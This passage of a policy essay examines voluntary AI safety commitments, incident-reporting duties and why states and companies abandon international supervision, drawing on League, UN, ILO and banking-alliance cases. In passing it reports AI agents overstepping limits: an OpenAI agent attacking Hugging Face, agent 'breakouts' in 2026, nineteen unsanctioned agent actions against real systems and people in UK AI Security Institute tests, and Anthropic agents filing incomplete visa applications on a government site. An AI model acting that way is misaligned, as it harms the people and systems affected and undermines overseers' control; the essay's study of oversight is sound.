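OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed by 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no effective means of enforcement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had explained how the signatories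 would enforce the commitments.

### Seoul and Washington

The Paris Call cites an earlier set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that was in some ways stricter. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. If the company could not keep it below them, it would not develop or release the model.

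The Seoul commitments had a deadline and a condition for stopping, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. A company could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made promises to their own government about internal controls and outside auditors. They signed it after the summer's incidents. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

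On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the same date. An auditor inside the company could learn much more than the OECD does from a questionnaire. But none of the commitments CNA describes requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so other governments might learn nothing.

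The administration has been less consistent about incident reports. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), published on 9 October, described a new requirement that followed Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. In one incident, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. But on 17 October, according to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who heads the president's AI task force, said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting.

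In October the task force warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. On 12 November it instead asked government agencies to limit legal liability for such incidents for twelve months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the proposed protection as one for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and adds that work on national reporting standards for AI developers was under way.

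Leniency may well produce more reports than a vague threat, since a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to keep quiet. It would work better with a firm deadline, so that a company would lose its protection if it waited for someone else to discover the incident.

Few companies have made all of these promises. The table shows ten developers and the dates of the lists that include them.

| Company | Seoul, May 2024 | Hiroshima report, April 2025 | Hiroshima 2.0 pledge, May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, 10 November 2026 |
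|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

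OpenAI is the only one of the ten on every list, and an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, which also signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI signed with the US government but not in Paris. They may be more willing to make promises to their own government than to a group of foreign ones, or they may have objected to something in the Paris text.

### What governments report and require

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a treaty on AI that would make governments report instead of companies. Under Article 24, each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must describe what it has done about AI used by public authorities and about the risks from private companies' AI. A party can either apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly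 or deal with those risks by other means.

The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025, so no state's first report can be due before 2028. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden, but signing alone does not oblige a state to report. China did not take part in the negotiations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that no African state did either, and that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the committee had finished the text.

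That paper mainly covers domestic rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. It records the rules they had at the end of July 2026 on assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven covered all four areas, and only five of those had more than one provision in each.

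Where AI incidents must be reported to an authority, the duty usually comes from older rules that apply to companies that use AI, online platforms or firms that already have a regulator, rather than to AI developers. A bank may therefore have to tell its supervisor that an AI system failed, while the company that trained the model has no duty to tell anyone in that country. A state that had to report incidents to an international body might then know a good deal about its banks but almost nothing about the model.

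A 2025 law in California, where several frontier developers are based, does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and allows fines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites Gomez and others (2026), who compared this law with the EU's AI Act and found the same three gaps in both. Neither law requires reports of near misses, provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or lets an authority treat an incident as more serious because the harm would be irreversible. The mapping also found these gaps across its own sample.

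The first gap would matter in a case like Anthropic's visa applications. An official might delete one incomplete form on a government website as a nuisance, but twenty from the same developer's agents would be a sign that something has gone wrong with the tests. An international body could notice such patterns only if it received small reports from many countries.

### Scores for keeping promises

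The most detailed study of whether developers kept a set of promises covers the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on its public record. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

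The scores in this study reflect only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security for its weights would score zero if it had not described that security publicly. A company could also earn points for a safeguard that its engineers ignored. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after Seoul. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve in each area would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall was not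 due to a lack of known methods. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI, who co-wrote the study, later signed the Paris Call.

Transparency may have declined. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours strict regulation, graded leading developers twice in 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+.

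These scores depend on what the graders thought important and are based largely on documents. They are still useful for checking whether a company kept its promise to publish something, which was the easiest of its commitments to meet.

### Late and missing documents

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025. It published the model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, 22 days later, on 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was keeping its promises.

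Both sides had a reasonable argument, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a model's safety documents. People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without that information if "release" covers any version the public can use, but the model card was early if the word means only the finished product. A body overseeing such commitments could settle the question for all companies with a single definition of "release".

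OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its safety document 23 days later, on 25 February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety document, on the grounds that the model was not a frontier model. The distinction was reasonable, but OpenAI alone decided whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model.

xAI published only a draft safety framework by the Seoul deadline of February 2025 and said that it would finish the document within three months. It missed that date as well and published the final version in August. In the meantime, in July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, which also followed in August.

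People noticed these delays because everyone can see when a company releases a model. An incident may be known only inside the company, in which case nobody outside notices if it goes unreported. CNA reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' 2026 breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The public also learned of some incidents from the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten of its own test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*.

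A duty to report incidents therefore needs a second source of information more than a duty to report releases does. This could be an institute that runs its own tests, a whistleblower or the owner of computers that an AI agent entered. Without a second source, a supervisory body could not tell a developer that had no incidents from one that had hidden them.

### From publication to practice

A company can publish a report on time and describe its practices accurately without changing any of them. This is probably true of most first reports under the Hiroshima framework, since the questionnaire covers what a company already does. Only later reports could show that reporting had changed what companies do, and someone would have to check whether a new answer described a new practice or just used better wording.

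In at least one case, a published policy seems to have affected what a developer did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had passed the policy's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. The policy then required Anthropic to apply stricter security and stronger filters, and the company announced that it had done so. Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the result, and it might have added the safeguards anyway. But the published threshold gave outsiders something more specific to ask about than a general promise to act responsibly would have.

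Researchers disagree about whether stricter reporting rules in one market would change practice elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes an argument by Christoph (2026) that developers can keep a model identical everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers the minimum. Maintaining two sets of paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Under privacy law, by contrast, companies that had rebuilt their data systems for Europe had no reason to run a weaker system for everyone else.

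The mapping also cites an earlier opposing argument by Iradukunda (2025) that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon will not usually train a second version for Brazil without the refusals. Iradukunda's argument seems right for safeguards inside the model, while Christoph's fits disclosure better. A Brazilian hospital might benefit from a safeguard that European rules led to, without ever receiving the document that explained it.

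## When states stop engaging

AI developers have so far mostly published late or left out information. Governments have gone much further, and some have left the supervising organisation. The table lists the steps from mildest to most drastic.

| Step | Case | What the supervisory body could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | Uganda sent the UN's racial discrimination committee a report in 2025 that was due in 2005 | Add it to the queue |
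| Empty report | New Zealand's report gave the Mandates Commission no warning of the unrest in Samoa in 1926 | Question New Zealand's representative and read petitions |
| Absence from a review | The United States sent nobody to its Universal Periodic Review in November 2025 | Set a new date |
| Refusal to answer petitions | Belarus told the Human Rights Committee in 2012 that it would disown findings on petitions it thought wrongly registered | Decide on the petitioners' evidence |
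| Withdrawal from the petition procedure | Jamaica left the Optional Protocol, which lets individuals petition the same committee, in 1997 | Finish pending petitions and go on reviewing reports |
| Withdrawal from the body | The United States left the ILO in 1977 and returned in 1980 | Carry on without a quarter of its budget |

States don't always take these steps in order. Japan left the League of Nations first and stopped reporting to it years later.

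### Japan leaves the League but keeps reporting

Japan governed the Caroline, Marshall and Mariana Islands in the Pacific under a League mandate. In February 1933 the League's Assembly refused to recognise the state Japan had set up after invading Manchuria. Japan gave notice on 27 March that it would leave the League, and its membership ended two years later.

Japan intended to keep the islands. Its Foreign Office argued that the Allies, not the League, had handed out the mandates, according to newspaper reports that American diplomats forwarded to the US State Department. Japan could have used the same argument to justify ending its reports, but the British foreign secretary told Parliament in 1934 that it was still sending them annually, as Hansard's *Caroline and Marshall Islands* records.

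Japan probably kept reporting partly because of trade. *The Mandates in 1938* (Wright, 1939) cites a Japanese statement that seemed to link continued cooperation over the mandates to equal trading rights in all the mandated territories. If Japan had stopped reporting, other governments would also have had a reason to dispute its right to the islands.

The League didn't want a dispute either. In 1935 Prentiss Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, reported in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* that some League officials had wanted the Council to confirm Japan's rights and duties formally, in order to reassert its own authority. They knew the League could not take the islands away. They dropped the plan, presumably because the great powers disliked it, and one of them later thought this was for the best, because a formal confirmation would have set a precedent that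 a state could leave the League and keep its mandate.

In January 1937 the Council merely adopted a report saying that Japan "considered, rightly" that the mandate still bound it, according to Hansard (1937). The Commission could still ask questions, but it had no way to check the answers. The mandate banned military bases, but Wright notes concerns about expensive harbour dredging at Saipan, the island nearest the American base on Guam, and about how hard it was for foreigners to visit.

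The war in China ended the arrangement. In September 1938 Japan refused the Council's invitation to settle the conflict through the League. The Council then accepted a report, printed in Hansard (1938), which said that individual members could now apply the League's sanctions clause against Japan but that joint action was not assured. Japan decided within days to withdraw its representatives from the Mandates and Health Commissions, according to the New Zealand Herald's *League and Japan* (1938). A Foreign Office spokesman said that Japan would still keep the islands, the Evening Post's *To Retain Mandates* (1938) reported.

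The Commission examined Japan's report for 1937 that autumn without a Japanese representative present. A New Zealand delegate's account in the online archive Papers Past says that this put the Commission at "a considerable disadvantage". China asked how a new Japanese law on military service affected the islanders, but nobody could answer. The Council asked the Secretary-General to draw Japan's attention to the unanswered points. In December 1939 the Commission's chairman announced that no report for 1938 had arrived, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Mandates to Japan* (1939).

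Japan had therefore reported for more than five years after giving notice. It stopped because of a Council decision about a war, not because of how the Commission had treated its reports. A supervisory body within a larger organisation can lose a state over a dispute elsewhere in that organisation, and an AI body inside the UN would run the same risk.

### South Africa stops reporting and goes to court

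South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa after the Second World War, but the UN General Assembly refused its consent in 1946. From that year South Africa insisted that its mandate over the territory had ended with the League of Nations and that it did not have to accept UN supervision instead, according to Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023). It still sent the UN one report, covering 1946, and the Trusteeship Council replied with a long list of questions. The National Party, which introduced apartheid, won the 1948 election, and in July 1949 its government told the UN that it would send no more reports.

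The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether South Africa could do this. The Court's July 1950 opinion was advisory, so it did not bind South Africa. The Court's *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950) records a unanimous view that the territory was still under the mandate. The judges also concluded, by 12 votes to 2, that South Africa still had to submit reports and forward petitions, and that the UN had taken over the League's supervision.

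According to a later United Nations document, the Court distinguished South Africa's duties in governing the territory from its duties under international supervision. South Africa claimed that the system of supervision had ended with the League. The Court answered that the inhabitants still needed the protection of supervision, and that South Africa could not keep its rights under the mandate while denying its duties.

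South Africa ignored the opinion, so the UN set up a committee to examine the territory without South African help. Two more opinions settled how the committee could proceed. The International Court of Justice's *Voting Procedure on Questions relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955) let the General Assembly decide by its usual two-thirds majority instead of the League Council's unanimity rule, which would have let South Africa veto any conclusion about itself.

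The International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956) considered whether petitioners could speak to the committee in person. The Court held by 8 votes to 5 that they could, partly because the committee was receiving no information from South Africa. South Africa's refusal to report therefore helped its critics get the kind of hearing that the League had denied to Nelson and the Samoans.

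Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, then sought a judgment that would bind South Africa. They sued in 1960, and in 1962 the Court decided by 8 votes to 7 that it could hear the case. In 1966 the judges split 7 to 7, and the president used his casting vote to dismiss the case without a ruling on apartheid in the territory. The Court held that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

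The defeat angered so many governments that the General Assembly declared the mandate over in October 1966, by 114 votes to 2. The Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1970 and asked the Court what this meant for other countries. In June 1971 the Court advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to leave. According to PastPaperHero's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia*, a study guide for law students, other states must not treat South African rule there as lawful or help to maintain it, but they may still recognise acts that ordinary people depend on, such as registration of births and marriages.

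South Africa stayed in Namibia until the territory became independent in 1990, after a long guerrilla war and a settlement that also covered Cuban troops in Angola. The opinions did not bring about independence alone, and perhaps did not hasten it much, but they denied South Africa the title it wanted and made investment riskier. The United States had already told its companies in 1970 that it would not defend any new rights they acquired from South Africa against a later, lawful government.

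South Africa therefore faced very mild consequences for refusing to report in the first seventeen years and rather more serious ones after that. The consequences came from the General Assembly, the Security Council and other governments. A supervisory body working alone would have had no reports to examine.

### Leaving the petition procedure alone

Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Guyana had a narrower objection, which concerned the death penalty. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Jamaica and for Trinidad and Tobago, ruled on the case of two Jamaicans who had spent fourteen years on death row. It held that executing anyone after more than five years on death row would probably be inhuman treatment. A prisoner's domestic appeals, a petition to the Human Rights Committee and another to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights could easily take longer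 than that. Delay at the Committee could therefore reduce a death sentence to life imprisonment, even though the Committee's findings were not binding.

Jamaica gave each of the two bodies a six-month deadline, which they did not meet. In October 1997 it became the first state to withdraw from the Optional Protocol. Trinidad withdrew in May 1998 and rejoined the same day with a reservation that barred petitions from prisoners sentenced to death. Guyana did much the same in January 1999.

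Rawle Kennedy, a prisoner on Trinidad's death row, petitioned anyway. In November 1999 the Committee held that the reservation was invalid because it gave one group less protection than everyone else. Four members disagreed, reasoning that a state free to reject the whole procedure should also be free to accept part of it. In March 2000 Trinidad left the procedure completely, so Trinidadians beaten by the police could no longer petition either. Guyana kept its reservation and remained in the procedure.

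The majority had a good legal argument, since a committee that lets governments exclude the most desperate petitioners does little to help those petitioners. But the dissenters were right about the likely result. The withdrawals were meant to allow executions to go ahead. Trinidad hanged ten men in 1999, while Jamaica has hanged nobody since 1988.

Belarus left for less obvious reasons. It had ignored most of the Committee's findings for years and had executed several prisoners whose petitions were pending, despite the Committee's requests to wait. It withdrew from the Optional Protocol in November 2022, with effect from February 2023. By then it had also left the Aarhus Convention, whose members had suspended its privileges a year earlier. The Committee's findings had not constrained the government, so the withdrawal probably had more to do with its wider break with Western governments after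 the disputed 2020 election and the crackdown that followed.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights differs from the UN committees because its judgments are legally binding. Individuals can go to it directly only if their state has made a separate declaration. Twelve states had done so by 2021, and five withdrew their declarations between 2016 and 2025:

- Rwanda in 2016, days before a hearing in the case of Victoire Ingabire, a jailed opposition leader
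- Tanzania in November 2019, a week before the Court ruled against its mandatory death penalty
- Benin in March 2020, after the Court had intervened in a commercial dispute there
- Côte d'Ivoire in April 2020, a week after the Court told it to suspend the arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who wanted to run for president
- Tunisia in March 2025, after its president had jailed many of his opponents

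The Court let Ingabire's case go ahead, deciding that a state must give a year's notice of withdrawal and that withdrawal does not affect pending cases. In 2017 it found that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression. The Optional Protocol has a similar rule, with three months' notice. These rules deny a government the easiest benefit of withdrawal, which is escaping a pending case.

None of these states left the underlying treaty at the same time. Jamaica, Trinidad and Belarus still have to report to the Human Rights Committee, and other states or the African Commission can still take the five African governments to the Court. If petitions and reports to an AI body came under one agreement that states could not leave in part, a government that objected to a single petition would have to give up both or neither. That would make leaving harder, but a government that left anyway would also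 stop reporting. Separate agreements would be safer for a body that needs the reports most.

### The United States misses its review

The Trump administration objected to the UN Human Rights Council as a whole. In February 2025 it announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Council, although the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Deafening Silence* points out that the country was not a member at the time. The Universal Periodic Review also covers non-members. The United States did not submit its report for the review, which was due on 4 August, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *U.S. Failure to Participate in Scheduled Human Rights Review Betrays Nation's Values* (2025). On 28 August the government said that it would not take part.

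On 7 November the Council's president checked that no American delegation was in the room. The Council then adopted a decision on "non-cooperation" that urged the United States to resume cooperation and postponed the review (Raja, *Human Rights Council regrets US no-show at its human rights review*, 2025). Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) gives the new date as November 2026, or sooner if possible. The Council's rules commit it to addressing "persistent non-cooperation" but don't specify how.

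The only precedent was Israel, which cut off contact with the Council in March 2012 over an inquiry into its settlements. It missed its review in January 2013 but took part that October. Soon afterwards the Western group of states in Geneva admitted Israel, which had long wanted to join. Because Israel was eventually reviewed, Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) could still say that every UN member had been reviewed since the system began in 2006.

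The United States still drew some criticism in its absence. Cuba's representative told the meeting that Washington was afraid of the result, according to NDTV's *US Fails To Appear For Its Mandatory UN Human Rights Review*. Campaign groups had already submitted their own reports. But the Council did not get the American government's own answers, which no other source can replace.

Hostility to the Council does not fully explain the boycott. Trump had also withdrawn the United States from the Council in 2018, and his officials still attended the American review in November 2020. The other thirteen states due for review in the same 2025 session all took part, so the boycott did not immediately spread.

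### What predicts withdrawal from international organisations

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), the broadest study of the subject, counts 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions. The other 387 were withdrawals up to 2022, which is three to four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. The study includes only organisations that rest on a treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found most of the exits in news reports and others in archives, and combined statistical tests with case studies.

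One view is that withdrawal is mainly a bargaining move by a government that has failed to change the organisation from inside. Governments whose policies have drifted from those of other members are more likely to leave. So are countries whose power is declining, because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then stayed after winning better postal rates. By some counts, governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave.

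Half of the states that leave an international organisation come back. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members to use that time to negotiate instead of treating the decision as final.

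Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report in *Exit from International Organizations* that after a country leaves an international organization, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it or elect it to the Security Council. The loss of Security Council votes would not affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats.

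One state's exit from an international organisation rarely leads others to leave, but a powerful state's exit can. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. Losing founding members also makes an organisation more likely to collapse. An AI body would therefore be especially vulnerable if the United States joined at the start and then left, because it would lose a founding member that is also powerful and home to several frontier developers.

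The study finds no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, though other researchers dispute the finding on nationalism. It also finds that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which is encouraging, but self-selection may explain it. The data cover membership of organisations, so they exclude the withdrawals from petition procedures described above, several of which came within days of a ruling or hearing that the government disliked.

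A legal right to leave seems to matter less than one might expect. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely. In August 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. The lack of an exit clause kept North Korea in the treaty but did not make it report reliably. It later sent a report and went through a review in 2001, but it missed the next deadline in 2004.

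### The conditions the cases share, and a state that stayed

Most departures followed a dispute over a policy the government regarded as essential. A few followed a change of government, and some came after another state had left. Leaving also did the governments little harm in the short run. Australia is a useful test because it met all these conditions and did not leave.

The Human Rights Committee has repeatedly found against Australia over its detention of asylum seekers since it decided a Cambodian asylum seeker's case in 1997. In 2013 it found that Australia had arbitrarily detained 46 refugees on security grounds they were not allowed to see. In January 2025 it published two findings that Australia was responsible for asylum seekers it had sent to Nauru. Both main parties have supported mandatory detention, and Australia could leave the Optional Protocol with three months' notice.

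Australia came closest to disengaging in August 2000, after the racial discrimination committee criticised sentencing laws that fell heavily on Aboriginal people. John Howard's government announced it would cooperate with the UN committees more selectively and usually refuse their requests to visit. It did not withdraw from any petition procedure, and the next government accepted a new one, on women's rights, in 2008.

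| Case | Dispute over a core policy | Recent change of government | Another state had gone first | Supervision got in the policy's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1938 | War in China | No | Germany and Italy had left the League | Slightly, through possible sanctions by members |
| South Africa, 1949 | Control of the territory | Yes | Japan had stopped reporting | Yes, it stood in the way of annexation |
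| Jamaica, 1997 | Death penalty | No | No | Yes, it delayed executions |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2020 | Prosecution of a rival | No | Three states had left | Yes, through a binding order |
| Belarus, 2022 | Executions and political repression | No | Jamaica and Trinidad, long before | Hardly |
| United States, 2025 | No single ruling | Yes | Israel, which returned | No |
| Australia, which stayed | Detention of asylum seekers | Several | Jamaica and Trinidad | Hardly |

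Jamaica and Australia differ most clearly in the last column. A petition from a Jamaican prisoner could stop an execution because the Privy Council counted the time the petition took. Australian courts do not enforce the Committee's findings, so the government could reject them and keep detaining people. Leaving would have brought Australia criticism and gained it almost nothing, so in the earlier model its best choice was to stay and break the rule.

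This comparison covers only a handful of cases, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Australia also has campaigners, opposition parties and a diplomatic reputation that would have made withdrawal more awkward than it was for Belarus. But the comparison suggests that harsh criticism alone rarely drives a state out. The risk is greater when a petition can interrupt something the government badly wants to do, even if the finding is not binding.

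Belarus and the United States do not fit this explanation, since supervision barely constrained them. Both had moved away from most other members on many subjects, the pattern that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe. A supervisory body can do something about departures over supervision itself, for example by deciding urgent petitions quickly, as Jamaica had asked. It can do much less about a government that rejects the institution whatever the body decides. Trump refused to accept "globalist regulation" of AI before any international body had made a finding about an American developer.

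## When companies stop engaging

A company can usually avoid supervision without withdrawing from anything. It can leave the Hiroshima questionnaire blank or decline mediation at an OECD contact point, and it does not have to explain why. Five disputes since 2012 provide more evidence of why companies disengage. The main cause seems to have differed in each: a finding that extended the rules, political pressure at home, a request from the home government, fear of legal consequences, and competition.

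### A finding that extended the rules

The employers' dispute at the ILO is over whether its main treaty on unions covers strikes. Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects the right of unions and employers' organisations to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but never mentions strikes. The Committee of Experts, the lawyers who examine governments' reports, wrote in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1992 it had concluded that the convention covered strikes, as the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts.

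This caused no fundamental controversy at first, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). Employers' representatives began to object openly in 1989. The end of the Cold War may have contributed, since Western employers no longer needed the convention to criticize communist governments.

In June 2012 the employers and workers met to choose which governments would have to answer questions at the annual conference. Jeffrey Vogt, a union lawyer, writes that the employers refused without warning to accept any list that included a case in which the experts had commented on the right to strike. They also wanted a disclaimer on the experts' survey of that subject. The two sides could not agree, so the conference committee examined no cases that year. Even a government accused of forced labour avoided questioning because of a dispute over how to interpret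 a different treaty.

In 2013 the employers asked for the experts' reports to include a statement that their views were neither authoritative nor binding. Talks broke down again in June 2014, according to Education International's *Employers attack workers’ right to strike* (2014). IndustriALL's *Workers have the right to strike*, also a union account, reports that 19 cases ended without conclusions at a June conference after the employers demanded a disclaimer. A joint declaration in 2015 eased the conflict but left the question open. Since 2012 the committee has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on individual cases under the convention. The employers therefore got much of what they wanted on this subject without leaving the ILO.

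The International Organisation of Employers' *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* says that employers accept a right to strike but want governments, employers and workers to decide its limits together. Wolters Kluwer's *Right to Strike at the International Court of Justice* says that employers also worried about political strikes and strikes in essential services, and objected to the influence the experts' findings had elsewhere.

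That influence probably explains why they fought so hard over non-binding findings. The Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) notes that OECD guidelines and several trade agreements incorporate the convention. A union could cite the experts' reading in court, much as Jamaican prisoners used a non-binding petition to delay an execution.

The ILO's constitution lets it refer disputes about a convention to the International Court of Justice, but the Governing Body did not refer the dispute over the right to strike until November 2023, eleven years after the breakdown. A day later it declined to add a new standard on strikes to the next conference's agenda (ILO, 2023). At the hearings in October 2025, Harold Koh, for the unions, warned that if the court did not uphold the right, employers would contest it country by country, starting where courts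 were compliant. Roberto Suárez Santos, for the employers, replied that national rules on strikes differed too much for anyone to read an abstract right into the convention. The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* reports both arguments.

On 21 May 2026 the Court advised by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. It reasoned that a strike is one of the main activities by which workers defend their interests, and it gave "great weight" to what the ILO's supervisory bodies had said. Novitz and Hendy (2026) strongly support the unions' side in their commentary, *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’*, and were surprised only that the judges were not unanimous.

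However, the Court did not set the limits of the right or decide whether the experts had the authority to interpret the convention. The workers had wanted to ask about that authority too, but the Governing Body dropped the question before it voted. Wolters Kluwer therefore expects the opinion to be a turning point but probably not the end of the dispute. The Governing Body was due to consider what to do next in November 2026, according to UN News (2026).

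In the view of ten judges, the employers had a weak case on what the convention means. They had a better case on procedure, because no conference of governments had ever voted for the experts' reading. An AI body would face the same complaint early, since its rules would have to cover incidents nobody had foreseen. If the body decided that a duty to report "cyber incidents" covered an agent that files false visa applications, a developer could fairly say it had never agreed to report such cases.

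### Political pressure at home

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members mainly because of politics in the United States. It started in 2021 with UN backing and asked banks to set targets for cutting the emissions they finance and to report publicly on their progress. TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage* puts its peak membership at almost 150 institutions.

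Republican politicians argued that banks which jointly restricted lending to fossil fuel companies could be breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. In November 2024 Donald Trump won the presidential election. That month a group of conservative state attorneys general sued several asset managers, including BlackRock and State Street, and cited their membership of climate coalitions as evidence of collusion. The banks then left in this order:

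- December 2024: Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America
- January 2025: Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase, then Canada's six largest banks
- Summer 2025: HSBC, followed by Barclays and UBS
- October 2025: the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation, and it ceased operating at once

The banks said little about politics. According to TRT World's *Morgan Stanley leaves climate coalition, days before Trump takes office*, Morgan Stanley gave no reason for leaving, but said its commitment to the transition "remains unchanged" and that it would keep reporting on its 2030 targets. The Canadian banks said they would continue their climate work on their own. Reporters linked the American departures to Republican pressure, as Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down* does. The timing makes that explanation convincing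 for the American banks.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost several of the world's largest banks within about a month. Fear of American attorneys general explains the European departures less well than the American ones, because European banks had less to fear from them. Barclays said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support Barclays's plans. Among states, one exit rarely leads to others unless the first country to leave is powerful.

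HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer of 2025, even though the members had voted that April to drop the requirement to align their targets with a limit of 1.5°C of warming. In terms of the earlier model, the vote made complying easier, but the American banks' problem was membership itself, because a bank that kept all its targets could still be sued for being a member.

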